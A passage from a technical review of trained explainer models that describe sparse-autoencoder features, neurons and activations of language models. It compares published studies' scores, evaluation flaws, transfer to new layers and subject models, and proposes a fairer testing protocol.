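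This test compared a human expert with the distilled GPT-4o mini, which wrote 25 descriptions per neuron. For each neuron, the team took each one's best-scoring description on the validation excerpts and scored it again on the test excerpts. The distilled model averaged 0.61 and the expert 0.55, and the model scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons. The test did not include the 8-billion-parameter explainer, so the result applies to that explainer only indirectly, through its similar simulation scores.

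The simulator behind those numbers was trained on descriptions much like the machine's, which could have favored them. The machine's descriptions also scored higher when a prompted Llama 3.1 70B was the simulator, by 0.38 to 0.34. The evidence was weaker, though, with the machine's descriptions ahead on 65 neurons and a p-value of 0.02 instead of $4\times10^{-9}$.

The unequal number of attempts is a bigger problem. If the scores of separate attempts vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the best of 25 beats the best of 3 by about 0.11 on average, which is nearly twice the machine's actual lead. The expert's three attempts probably did better than three independent ones would have, because the expert could use each score to revise the next description. Even so, the experiment compares a few minutes of a person's time with a search over 25 candidates, so it doesn't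 show that a single machine description is as good as a single human one. Limiting the machine to three attempts would have been fairer.

The machine's and the expert's descriptions often expressed the same idea and differed in the details. For the neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, both descriptions named the topic and then listed examples. The machine's examples included "off-policy" and "confidence rate", and its description scored 0.83. The expert's included "converge" and "outcome measures", and scored 0.74. Their scores were also correlated across neurons, so the machine usually did poorly on neurons that the expert could not describe well.

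This is still a clear improvement on 2023, when contractors wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 in OpenAI's project. Matching a person is enough for a job of this size, because at 3.6 minutes for each of the 917,504 ends, the expert would have needed about 55,000 hours, or 27 years of full-time work.

### Against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the main comparison with frontier models, He and colleagues scored descriptions by SAEExplainer, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 unseen features in each of six layers. The table gives SAEExplainer's score, then the better of the two frontier models' scores, in percent. The input score concerns what activates the feature, and the output score concerns its effect on what the subject model writes.

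| Subject model and layer | Generation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 46.1 / 40.0 | 77.3 / 77.0 | 71.0 / 63.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 54.5 / 49.4 | 84.3 / 86.3 | 72.3 / 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 58.4 / 55.7 | 68.0 / 63.3 | 76.0 / 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 52.3 / 49.7 | 77.7 / 77.3 | 77.0 / 75.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 53.6 / 44.4 | 82.7 / 73.3 | 67.7 / 62.3 |
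| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 26.6 / 18.8 | 51.0 / 46.7 | 38.3 / 40.0 |

SAEExplainer is ahead in 16 of the 18 cells. In the first row, it scores 46.1 for generation, compared with 40.0 for Claude and 38.9 for GPT-5. Its average lead over the better frontier model is 5.6 points for generation, 4.2 for output and 2.8 for input.

Some of the wins and both of the losses are too small to mean much. With 300 features, each 0.3-point input lead is a difference of one feature, and the two losses are differences of six and five features. Retraining could change scores by that much. He et al. trained the explainer four times on another layer of Gemma-2-9B with different random seeds, and the standard deviation was 1.0 point for generation, 1.7 for input and 1.8 for output.

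The significance tests covered only layer 15 of Llama and compared SAEExplainer only with Neuronpedia's defaults and GPT-5. SAEExplainer's generation score was 5.9 points above GPT-5's, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 9.7, but GPT-5 scored two points lower in that test than in the main table. The lead in the main table is 3.9 points, and an interval with the same margin would barely exclude zero. SAEExplainer's lead over Claude on that layer is 2.7 points, and an interval with the same margin would include zero. So SAEExplainer probably beats GPT-5 on this layer, but there isn't enough evidence to distinguish it from Claude.

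The generation score used to evaluate SAEExplainer also closely resembles its training reward. The preference pairs used in training favored the description whose test texts activated the feature most. In both training and evaluation, a language model writes sentences of 15 to 30 words from the description, and the feature's activation on them decides the result. He et al. sensibly used a different prompt for the evaluation so that the explainer could not simply adapt to the training prompt, but the test is still nearly the same.

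SAEExplainer's 4-point lead on the output score is better evidence that the gains are real and is hard to attribute to training on the test, because the reward never involved amplifying a feature. The lead may come partly from the input, since SAEExplainer works from the feature's vector, while prompted models usually work from texts that activate the feature.

GPT-5 and Claude had no feedback, and Pepper and colleagues give a rough idea of how much it might have helped. They had a language model paraphrase existing labels, kept the best of six versions of each by generation score, and rescored it on fresh texts. This raised the hit rate by 4.5 to 10.4 points over the original labels on four SAEs. SAEExplainer's generation scores are 2.7 to 9.3 points higher than the better frontier model's. The two measures differ, since the hit rate is more lenient, but a frontier model that wrote six descriptions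 and kept the best one might well close the gap. It would have to repeat that search for every feature, whereas SAEExplainer needed it only during training.

Human annotators also did best with SAEExplainer's descriptions. In the human test described earlier, they were right 43.7 times out of 50 on average, 3 more than with Claude's descriptions and about 6 more than with GPT-5's. The three annotators made 150 judgments per explainer in total. If those judgments are independent, SAEExplainer's lead over GPT-5 is nearly three standard errors. Its lead over Claude is about one and a half, so it could be chance.

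Training alone does not guarantee these results. He and colleagues tested activation oracles, which are models trained to answer open questions about activations. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the oracles' generation score was 20.3, slightly below that of Neuronpedia's default explanations. Human judges using the oracles' answers were right 31.7 times out of 50, about the same as with the defaults. Both frontier models compared with SAEExplainer date from 2025, so it is unclear how SAEExplainer would do against the strongest models of late 2026.

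### Against the descriptions it learned from

Li and colleagues trained an explainer to imitate written labels, and on unseen SAE features it scored slightly higher than Neuronpedia's own labels. Its simulation score was 45.1 and the labels scored 43.3, a small lead given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. Two other trained explainers scored lower than the labels. One built on the instruction-tuned version of the subject model scored 42.7, and one built on Qwen3-8B, a model from another family, scored 40.6.

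The judge model's similarity rating could never have revealed this, because Neuronpedia's label itself scores 100 by definition.

Pepper and colleagues found a much larger gain for their adapters, at least on one SAE, and ran the most careful controls of these teams. Each method got six candidate labels per feature, which went through the selection and rescoring described earlier. One baseline repeated the original label six times, and another used the original plus five paraphrases. Standard errors are between 0.6 and 1.5 points. The adapter in each row is the best one trained on that SAE's labels.

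| Subject model and SAE | Adapter | Label and paraphrases | Label repeated | Untrained injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, Goodfire | 69.7% | 60.4% | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Goodfire | 59.2% | 56.1% | 50.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 46.1% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 30.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 38.9% | 39.1% | 32.6% | 28.5% |

The main result, in the first row, is 70% against 50%. Paraphrases of the same label reach 60.4%, so about half of that gap comes from having six wordings to choose from. The adapter adds the other 9 points. It beats the paraphrases by 3 to 5 points on the two SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, but has no lead on Gemma-2-9B.

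The gap is even smaller on a second measure, coverage, which is the share of features that at least one generated text activates. On the 70B model, the adapter covered 83.2% of features and the paraphrases 79.8%. On the Goodfire SAE for the 8B model, the paraphrases covered slightly more, 89.5% compared with the adapter's 87.7%.

The results differed again on detection, which is measured by F1, a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 1. On Llama Scope, the best adapter and the original labels tied at 0.722. On the 70B model, the adapters reached 0.760 and 0.747, clearly above the original labels (0.673) and the paraphrases (0.701). Only the 70B model therefore shows a convincing gain on both scores. One possible reason is that larger models interpret their own vectors better, but the SAEs and their labels also differ.

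This set-up favors the adapters because the subject model wrote the descriptions (with the adapter), wrote the test conversations and judged the detection excerpts. The model may respond better to its own phrasing than to labels from another source. Repeating the test with a different model as generator and judge would show how much this matters.

Second, a method's hit rate and F1 score usually come from different descriptions, because the team picked the best description separately for each score. The two scores can differ greatly, as they did for the assembly-code feature. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the spread of candidates as an advantage, since users can choose a broad or a specific description for their purpose. But someone who wants one label per feature will not get both published scores.

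### How a student can beat noisy labels

In the same study, Goodfire's label for one feature of its SAE was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which was also the label of fifty other features. This label was easy to beat, since only 2% of the texts that Llama wrote from it activated the feature. The adapter, which had not trained on this feature, described it as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and every text written from that description activated it.

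Pepper and colleagues compare this to regression, where a fitted line can be closer to the truth than the individual data points. Suppose each label equals the truth plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. In an ordinary linear regression with $p$ parameters and $n$ labels, the squared errors are roughly

$$\text{error of one label} = \sigma^2, \qquad \text{error of the fit} \approx \text{bias}^2 + \frac{p}{n}\,\sigma^2.$$

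With 1,000 labels and 100 parameters, random error contributes a tenth as much to the fit as to a single label. The bias term covers all error that does not average out, including any mistake the labels share.

The same logic applies to descriptions as to numbers. Take ten similar features that all respond to event-handling code. Four have labels that mention event handling, and the other six have six different bad labels. An explainer that learns these frequencies and writes the most likely label will describe all ten correctly, although only four of its examples were right. If the six bad labels are instead identical and mention completing a code snippet, the most likely label is the bad one, and the explainer will get all ten wrong. Stock phrases are therefore more damaging than scattered errors. The 51 features with the code-snippet label presumably have quite different directions, so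 most of the features nearest to each one have other labels.

A small adapter has another protection against bad labels because it has almost no capacity to memorize an exception for one feature, and the frozen model that interprets the vector never trained on the bad label. The full-matrix adapter lacks this protection because it can memorize labels.

Complete rescues, where every version of the label failed on all ten texts and some adapter description succeeded on all ten, are rare. They occurred for 30 of 4,541 features in the Goodfire SAE for the 8B model and 87 of 3,243 in Llama Scope. Most of the average gain must come from smaller improvements on many features. A count of the opposite cases, where the label worked and the adapter failed completely, would help put these numbers in proportion.

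An explainer trained by imitation doesn't always outperform the descriptions it learns from. SAEExplainer did no better than its training descriptions after the warm-up, and moved clearly ahead only after training on activations. Imitation also passes on any flaw that the descriptions share, such as ignoring weaker activations.

### What agreement with the references measures

Meng and colleagues evaluated SAEVerbalizer by its agreement with reference explanations, not by activations. Their best explainer reached 52.3% agreement on typical filtered features. The test features were not in the training set, so the explainer has learned to extract some information from the vectors.

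The explainer agrees with the reference descriptions on 52.3% of features, but its accuracy could be higher or lower. Suppose that one reference in ten is wrong, that the judge never errs, and that each feature has only one right description. If the explainer reproduced every wrong reference, 10 of the 52.3 percentage points would be shared mistakes, and it would be right on 42.3% of features. If it was instead right wherever the reference was wrong, it would be right on 62.3%. An explainer trained on similar references is more likely than an independent one to share their mistakes.

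The judge adds more uncertainty. Meng and colleagues give some examples where the two descriptions differ but neither is clearly wrong. One feature peaks on the word "forever" in many contexts. Neuronpedia described it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the explainer's description was "forever", which is closer to what the exemplars contain. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often the explainer is better. Li and colleagues checked a similar judge against a person on 100 pairs of examples, asking which of two predictions was better. The person and the judge gave the same answer, including ties, for 64 pairs and opposite answers for only 3. In the rest, only one of them saw a tie. A judge like this is good enough to rank explainers with very different scores, but a gap of a few points could reflect the judge's biases.

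An agreement score also needs a stronger baseline than the untrained model. In the tests by Li and colleagues, copying the label of the nearest training feature achieved about three quarters of the trained explainer's judge score. If lookup worked as well on SAEVerbalizer's features, a large part of the 52.3% agreement would require no skill at reading vectors. The hand-picked tests with two combined directions suggest that SAEVerbalizer does more than lookup, but they don't measure how much more.

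Meng and colleagues say that agreement does not establish that a description is correct. They could not compare their explainer directly with SAEExplainer because the two teams used different subject models and SAEs and, as far as Meng and colleagues knew, the SAEExplainer weights were not public. The 52.3% is not comparable with SAEExplainer's generation score of 52.3 on layer 25 of Llama, because the two figures measure different things.

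### A fair test

None of these comparisons settles whether a trained explainer is as good as its rivals. Pepper and colleagues come closest, with equal numbers of candidates, fresh texts for the final score and a paraphrase control, but they had no outside scorer and no frontier model among the baselines. A better test would combine the good parts of all five studies:

1. **Sample features at random from the whole SAE**, excluding those that the explainer trained on. Filtering for clear features first, as in the SAEVerbalizer test, makes every explainer look better than it will be in use. About 1,000 features is a reasonable number. With 300, the margin on a difference in generation scores was almost 4 points, and because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample, 1,200 features would halve it.

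2. **Give every method the same number of candidates.** It is worth running the test twice, with one candidate and then with six. The first run shows which explainer writes the best description on its first attempt. The second shows which is the best source of candidates for a search. Any frontier model in the test should get the same selection step, since a trained explainer may have absorbed feedback during training.

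3. **Use separate texts for writing, selecting and testing.** Choi and colleagues did this with three parts of their corpus. For generation scores, the equivalent is a new set of generated texts after the selection, as in the adapter study.

4. **Keep one description per feature and report every score for it.** Otherwise a method can look good on two scores with two incompatible sets of labels.

5. **Use two scores that fail in different ways.** Generation catches descriptions that are too broad, and detection catches those that are too narrow. The non-activating excerpts for detection should include some that contain the described word or topic. Fuzzing is a poor choice for either role. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the explainer, stable differences between features accounted for 75% and 85% of the variance in detection scores on their two subject models, but only 30% and 13% in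 fuzzing scores.

6. **Repeat the detection test on several random draws of excerpts**, with the same draws for every method. Detection was the steadiest of the four scores overall in that study, but across draws the stable share fell to 18% and 7%. Some of this may be due to how the team drew its samples. Averaging over draws is a cheap precaution either way.

7. **Take the scorer from a family that has no explainer in the test**, and don't reuse the simulator or text writer that supplied the training signal. If the test includes GPT, Claude and Llama explainers, a Gemini or Qwen model could do the scoring. A second scorer from yet another family would show whether the ranking depends on the reader.

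8. **Include simple baselines.** The original label repeated shows what the explainer adds to its training data. The label with paraphrases shows how much of that is just the benefit of choice. The label of the nearest training feature shows how much lookup can do. A label from a random feature gives the score of a description that is simply wrong, which is not always zero, because vague labels fit many texts.

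9. **Compare methods feature by feature**, with a bootstrap over features for the margin of error, and train the explainer with at least three random seeds. Differences smaller than the spread between seeds don't count as a win for either side.

This isn't very expensive. If five methods each write six candidate descriptions for each of 1,000 features, there are 30,000 descriptions to score. Paulo and colleagues' 2024 estimate for detection scoring with Claude 3.5 Sonnet works out at 5.5 cents per description, so selecting the winners would cost about $1,650, and scoring the 5,000 winners on five fresh draws would cost about $1,375 more. A smaller scorer would cost less but would make it harder to tell good explainers apart.

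## Using a trained explainer on new dictionaries, layers and kinds of unit

In most of the comparisons so far, the test features came from the same SAE as the training features. An explainer is more useful if it also works on other units of the same subject model, because otherwise each new set of units needs its own descriptions and training run. The evidence that explainers transfer is good for other SAEs on the same layer, mixed for other kinds of vector, and weakest for units outside the residual stream.

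### An early test on vision networks

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) tested how MILAN transfers, mostly between networks. Its human descriptions cover seven networks of four designs. AlexNet and ResNet152 are convolutional image classifiers, BigGAN is a convolutional image generator, and DINO is a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. AlexNet, ResNet152 and BigGAN each come in two versions, one trained on the object pictures of ImageNet and one on the scenes of Places365. DINO has only an ImageNet version.

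The team trained MILAN on some units and compared its descriptions of other units with those written by people. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which matches the vectors of the words in two texts and has a maximum of 1.

| Units for training | Units for testing | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the units in each network | The other 10% | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
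| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

How much an explainer's scores drop on a new network depends on the network. On BigGAN's units, MILAN scored about 0.5 after training on other BigGAN units and 0.34 after training only on classifiers. On ResNet152, its scores were low even after training on other units from the same network (0.35 and 0.28), so they had little room to fall.

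Training on more networks helped. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 when the team trained it on every network except the classifier being tested. For three of the four classifiers, this was about as good as training on the classifier's own units. An older method that picks one label from a fixed list of concepts scored 0.21 to 0.25. Some of MILAN's errors were odd, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. The team presents these tests as a sanity check, not as evidence that the descriptions are reliable.

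### Other SAEs on the same layer

For language models, a trained explainer is easiest to apply to a second SAE trained on the same layer. Both SAEs reconstruct the same vectors, so their decoder directions lie in the same space and the explainer needs no changes. Meng and colleagues applied their 27-billion-parameter explainer, trained on an SAE with 262,000 features, to an SAE with 65,000 features for the same layer. They filtered the test features of both SAEs in the same way.

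| Test features | Agreement on the training SAE | Agreement on the new SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Typical filtered features | 52.3% | 64.4% |
| Clearest features | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Clearest features with low index numbers | 80.5% | 56.5% |

The explainer clearly works on the new SAE, but the first two rows do not show that it works better there. The test features are different, and a smaller SAE tends to have broader features, which are easier to name. The 24-point drop in the last row is harder to explain, and it is too large to be chance even with 200 features per SAE.

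Two SAEs trained on the same vectors also tend to learn many similar directions, so a feature in the new SAE may have a near copy in the training set. Giving each new feature the label of the most similar training feature, as Li and colleagues did for their baseline, would show how much of the 64.4% comes from these near copies.

Pepper and colleagues ran a broader test with their adapters for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each adapter on Llama Scope features, Goodfire features or Wikipedia topic vectors, then tested it on all three. The two SAE columns below show hit rates. The last column shows the share of topics that came first in the search test, using the best of six descriptions.

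| Training data | Adapter | Llama Scope | Goodfire | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Scale and bias | 46.1% | 52.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama Scope | With low-rank term | 44.6% | 42.1% | 0.8% |
| Goodfire | Scale and bias | 47.6% | 59.2% | 8.4% |
| Goodfire | With low-rank term | 43.6% | 55.2% | 2.8% |
| Topics | Scale and bias | 39.3% | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Topics | Full matrix | 22.1% | 32.0% | 93.7% |
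| None (untrained injection) | | 30.1% | 36.4% | 1.3% |

The simplest adapter, a scale and a bias, transfers best in every case. Adding a low-rank term to the adapter trained on Llama Scope lowers the score by 1.5 points on Llama Scope and by 10 points on Goodfire. A full matrix trained on topic vectors is the best adapter for topics, but on SAE features it does worse than no training at all. Topic vectors fill so few dimensions that training on them gives the matrix little information about the rest of the space, where SAE directions also lie, a problem the scale and bias avoid.

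The source of the labels seems to matter as much as the SAE. On Llama Scope features, the Goodfire adapter had a slightly higher hit rate than the one trained on Llama Scope's own labels. Pepper and colleagues suggest that Goodfire's labels may be better or suit a chat model better. The Llama Scope adapter did better on detection, with an F1 score of 0.706 compared with 0.677 for the Goodfire adapter.

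On Llama Scope features, the topic adapter with a scale and a bias had a higher hit rate than untrained injection but a lower detection score, 0.519 against 0.577. The likely reason is that Claude wrote the adapter's training labels under instructions to make each one identify a single topic uniquely. An explainer trained on such labels may name one good example of what a feature responds to. Texts about that example activate the feature, but a judge who reads the description misses the feature's other uses.

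The results on Gemma-2-9B are worse. Adapters trained on topics had lower hit rates on SAE features than untrained injection, which had 28.5%. The rates were 17.1% for the simplest adapter (scale and bias), 26.1% with a low-rank term and 16.5% with a full matrix.

### Whole activations and differences between them

Li and colleagues also tested whether an explainer trained only on SAE features could describe whole activations, the residual-stream vectors of single tokens. Neuronpedia has no reference descriptions for such vectors, so the test needs another way to define a correct description.

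They treat any vector $v$ as if it were a unit. Its activation on token $t$ of a text $x$ is the inner product

$$a_v(x, t) = \langle h_t(x),\, v\rangle,$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the residual-stream vector of that token at the layer that $v$ came from. The value is high when the token's vector points the same way as $v$. The explainer describes $v$, and the description gets an ordinary simulation score against the values of $a_v$.

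For the whole-activation test, $v$ is the vector of one token in a passage of web text. For the difference test, Li and colleagues ran the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in their subject, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", and subtracted one activation from the other. This cancels most of what the prompts share and leaves the effect of swapping the cities.

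The scores for Llama-3.1-8B explaining itself, on a scale to 100, were:

| Vectors | Trained explainer | Untrained model, best of five scales | Label of the nearest training feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen SAE features | 45.1 | 36.4 | 33.7 |
| Whole activations | 49.7 | 43.3 | 38.9 |
| Activation differences | 32.0 | 21.0 | 18.5 |

The trained explainer outperforms both baselines on the two kinds of vector it never trained on. It leads the nearest-feature lookup by about 11 points on whole activations and 13.5 on differences. It leads the untrained model, the stronger baseline, by 6.4 points on whole activations and 11 on differences. Whole activations may be the easiest case for the untrained model because its own layers normally process vectors of that kind.

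The score can miss omissions in a description, which matters more for whole activations than for SAE features. A whole activation may encode the current word, the topic and a prediction of the next word. A description that covers only the strongest of these could still predict fairly well which other tokens have similar vectors, so a score of 49.7 gives little indication of how much of the activation the description leaves out.

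Pepper and colleagues tested whether descriptions can recover an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which the model completes with "Athens", possibly after first identifying the author as Plato. They chose 500 questions that the model could answer immediately and whose intermediate step it could also identify. They then generated descriptions of the activations at every layer and at many positions, and searched them for the unstated name.

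| Adapter (scale and bias) | Questions where some description named the intermediate step |
|---|---|
| Trained on topic vectors | 91.0% |
| Trained on SAE features | 66.4% |
| Untrained injection | 56.4% |

A question counted as a success if even one description mentioned the hidden step, and the published compute figures imply about 6,400 descriptions per question. On questions where both methods succeeded, the hidden step appeared in 4.26% of the topic adapter's descriptions and 0.38% of those from untrained injection. Someone who reads only one description of one activation can therefore expect to miss the hidden step nearly every time.

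The gap between the two trained adapters probably comes from what they learned to describe. Many SAE features track particular words, and the adapter trained on them often just named the current word, even at fairly late layers. Topic vectors come from the end of a prompt, after the topic's name, so describing them requires more than naming the current word. The kind of training vector mattered more here than having trained on SAE features. The topic adapter was trained only on vectors from layer 19.

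### Neurons, attention outputs and transcoders

Li and colleagues mention only in a footnote, without scores, that their explainers did poorly on features from outside the residual stream. They suspect that the problem is inserting the vector as a token embedding, because that is the start of the residual stream and a vector from elsewhere may not fit there.

Another possible cause is that some units respond to one thing and write another. An SAE feature on the residual stream fires when the stream contains something like its decoder direction, and it adds that same direction to the reconstruction, so the decoder direction usually describes both its input and its output fairly well. A neuron has separate input and output weights. Suppose a neuron fires on "Eiffel" and adds a vector that makes "Tower" more likely. An explainer given the output weights could reasonably describe towers, and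 a score based on activating texts would count that as a mistake. The same problem affects transcoders, which are sparse networks that learn to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input, because their features also have separate input and output vectors.

An SAE trained on attention outputs avoids the mismatch because it reconstructs the same vectors it takes as input. However, those vectors are only one block's contribution to the residual stream, and they may point in directions that were rare in the explainer's training data.

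Llama's neurons pose another difficulty, because a negative activation adds the reverse of the neuron's output vector, and an explainer trained on SAE features has had no reversed directions in its training data. When Meng and colleagues reversed one feature's direction, the description changed from "recent events and time" to "dates and years". The two descriptions are related, but the feature has no negative activations to check the new one against.

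An explainer that reads example texts avoids these problems because its input has the same format for any unit with one activation per token. Choi and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns the model's internal representation into a number, and they expect their method to work on SAE features as well as neurons. In *ADAG*, their 8B explainer succeeded on groups of neurons, which is a small example of such transfer.

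### Early, middle and late layers

Scores differ a lot between layers, and the published patterns seem to conflict. SAEVerbalizer's agreement falls with depth. SAEExplainer does best 30% of the way through Gemma-2-9B (layer 12) and dips at 50% (layer 20). Transluce's simulation scores for Llama's neurons dip near layer 11 of 32, close to the relative depth where SAEExplainer peaks. Possible causes are harder features in some layers, worse training labels, or too few layers left to process the vector after injection.

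Injection can't explain the dips in the last two cases. Transluce's explainers read text instead of injected vectors. In the other case, He and colleagues always insert the vector after the explainer's second layer, so nearly the whole explainer processes it, whichever layer it came from.

Worse labels can't explain much of SAEExplainer's pattern either, because models that never trained on those labels show the same changes. The table gives the change in generation score, in points, between the two layers that He and colleagues compared in each subject model.

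| Subject model and layers | Neuronpedia's defaults | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 to 31 | +6.7 | +10.5 | +9.4 | +8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 to 25 | −6.1 | −7.8 | −6.0 | −6.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 to 22 | −21.5 | −16.7 | −25.6 | −27.0 |

The scores for all four sets of descriptions rise and fall together across layers. Since all four describe the same features and face the same test, some layers must have features that are harder to describe or harder to activate with written sentences. SAEExplainer's somewhat larger fall on Gemma-2-27B may be due to its training data, since its warm-up used 40,000 features at layer 10 and 20,000 at layer 22.

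SAEVerbalizer's decline looks different, because it injects at the SAE's own layer, which leaves few layers to process the injected input when the SAE is late in the model. In Meng and colleagues' tests with 12,000 training pairs at each layer, agreement for the 4-billion-parameter model was 32.9% at layer 9, 29.4% at layer 17, 21.9% at layer 22 and 11.2% at layer 29, after which only four layers remain.

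In all three of Meng and colleagues' models, only the SAE halfway through had too few filtered pairs for a training set of 24,000. This matches SAEExplainer's mid-depth dip and suggests that middle layers have more features without a clear pattern or a good label. The latest-layer SAEs in the two smaller models had enough good pairs for a set of 48,000 but the lowest agreement scores. A shortage of clear, well-labeled features therefore can't explain the late decline, and the best explanation is the lack of remaining layers.

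SAEExplainer's results at late layers support this. At 70% and 90% of Gemma-2-9B's depth, its input score stayed above 80%, so early injection lets an explainer describe what activates late features. Its output score kept falling, reaching its lowest value at 90% depth, so the features' effects on the model's writing became harder to describe. The comparison is indirect because every layer has its own SAE and the two teams used different models and scores. Training the same explainer on one late SAE, once with early injection and once with late injection, would settle the question.

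One explainer can describe features from many layers. Pepper and colleagues trained one scale-and-bias adapter on Llama Scope features from all 32 layers and compared it with 32 adapters, each trained on a single layer. The shared adapter had a hit rate of 65.7%, compared with 64.7% for the separate adapters and 41.0% for untrained injection. A success on any of four attempts counted as a hit, which inflates the rates, but the comparison is fair. The shared adapter had far more training data, which may have made up for any loss from mixing layers.

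### Checks before using an explainer on new units

Testing on about 300 random, unfiltered units is enough to catch a serious failure, since the margin of error on a pass rate near 50% is then about 6 points. The explainer should clearly beat both untrained injection of the same vectors, with a search over scales, and reusing the label of the nearest training vector. In the Gemma results, a trained adapter did worse than untrained injection on a new kind of vector. If most of the new vectors have very close neighbors in the training set, a good score is weak evidence of how well the explainer will do on the others.

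Pepper and colleagues chose new scales for each dataset in their transfer tests, so anyone using their adapters on a new dataset should do the same. For an explainer with a fixed injection strength, such as SAEVerbalizer, the user should check that the new vectors are residual-stream directions and normalize them in the same way as the training vectors.

An explainer's generation and detection scores should both improve before anyone uses it to label thousands of units, because the topic adapter on Llama improved one score and worsened the other. For neurons and transcoder features, the user also has to decide whether descriptions should cover what activates the unit or what the unit does to the output, and pick a test that measures the chosen one. Reading a few dozen descriptions next to the units' exemplars will often show habits carried over from training, such as naming the current word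 or giving one narrow example. If the explainer fails these checks, it may be enough to retrain it on a few thousand filtered descriptions of the new units, written from their exemplars.

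## Explaining a different subject model

Most explainers that read vectors are copies of the model they describe. A copy is the easiest choice because its layers already process vectors of the right size and kind. But then each subject model needs its own explainer of the same size. A team could instead use a larger model as the explainer, or train one explainer and reuse it for many subjects. How well either option works depends on what advantages a copy has over other models.

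### The privileged access hypothesis

Li and colleagues proposed the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own internal computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Training changes the explainer but not the subject model, so the computations the explainer describes are not strictly its own.

Li and colleagues trained five models to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B from the same Neuronpedia descriptions: Llama-3.1-8B itself, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, the chat version Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. The 70B model's vectors are twice as long as the subject's, so it needs a projection, a matrix that converts the subject's vectors to its own length. Qwen3-8B and one version of the 70B explainer began training with a random projection. For the other 70B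 version, they first fitted the projection on web text so that it turned the subject's vector for a token into something close to the 70B model's vector for the same token.

The table gives the scores out of 100. The last column shows how similar each explainer's internal vectors are to the subject's, by a measure described below.

| Explainer | Judged match, SAE features | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, whole activations | Simulation, activation differences | Similarity to subject |
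|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 | 0.1% |

On SAE features, the subject model beats Qwen3-8B by about 6 points on judged match and 4.5 points on simulation. On whole activations, which none of the explainers were trained on, it scores more than twice as high as Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B and both 70B explainers score lower on these than the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and the nearest-feature lookup.

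The projection probably accounts for much of this gap. Because it is trained on SAE directions, it may convert other kinds of vectors badly. Fitting it on real activations first raised the 70B model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

The subject's advantage was also larger when training descriptions were scarce. With 1,024 training features per layer, Qwen3-8B reached a judge score of about 25, compared with about 54 for Llama-3.1-8B. A square projection for vectors of 4,096 entries has 16.8 million parameters per layer, so 1,024 examples are unsurprisingly too few to learn it well.

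### Similar vectors or self-knowledge

Llama-3-8B is the most informative comparison in the table because it is a different model with the same architecture as the subject and nearly the same training. It ties with the subject on all four scores. If the subject had special knowledge of itself, it should have scored higher. The 70B model with a fitted projection also ties with the subject on simulation for SAE features.

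Li and colleagues themselves suggest that similarity between the two models' activations predicts how well one can explain the other. To measure it, they took the excerpts that most strongly activate a feature with direction $v$ and computed

$$s = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\langle h^{E}_t, v\rangle,\ \langle h^{M}_t, v\rangle\big)\Big],$$

where $h^{E}_t$ and $h^{M}_t$ are the explainer's and the subject's vectors for token $t$. A value near 1 means that the feature would be active on the same tokens if it read the explainer's vectors instead of the subject's. Scores mostly follow this measure, although the 70B model's simulation score on SAE features is higher than its similarity would suggest.

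Qwen's 0.1% is easy to misread because the measure depends on each model's coordinates. If someone rotated every internal vector in a copy of Llama in the same way and adjusted the weights to keep the outputs the same, the copy would still represent everything that Llama represents. But its similarity to Llama would be close to zero, and it could not read Llama's vectors without the rotation. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates. Qwen's low value is therefore weak evidence about whether it represents the same concepts as Llama, and a good projection might make up much of the difference. Li and colleagues did not report a fitted projection for Qwen.

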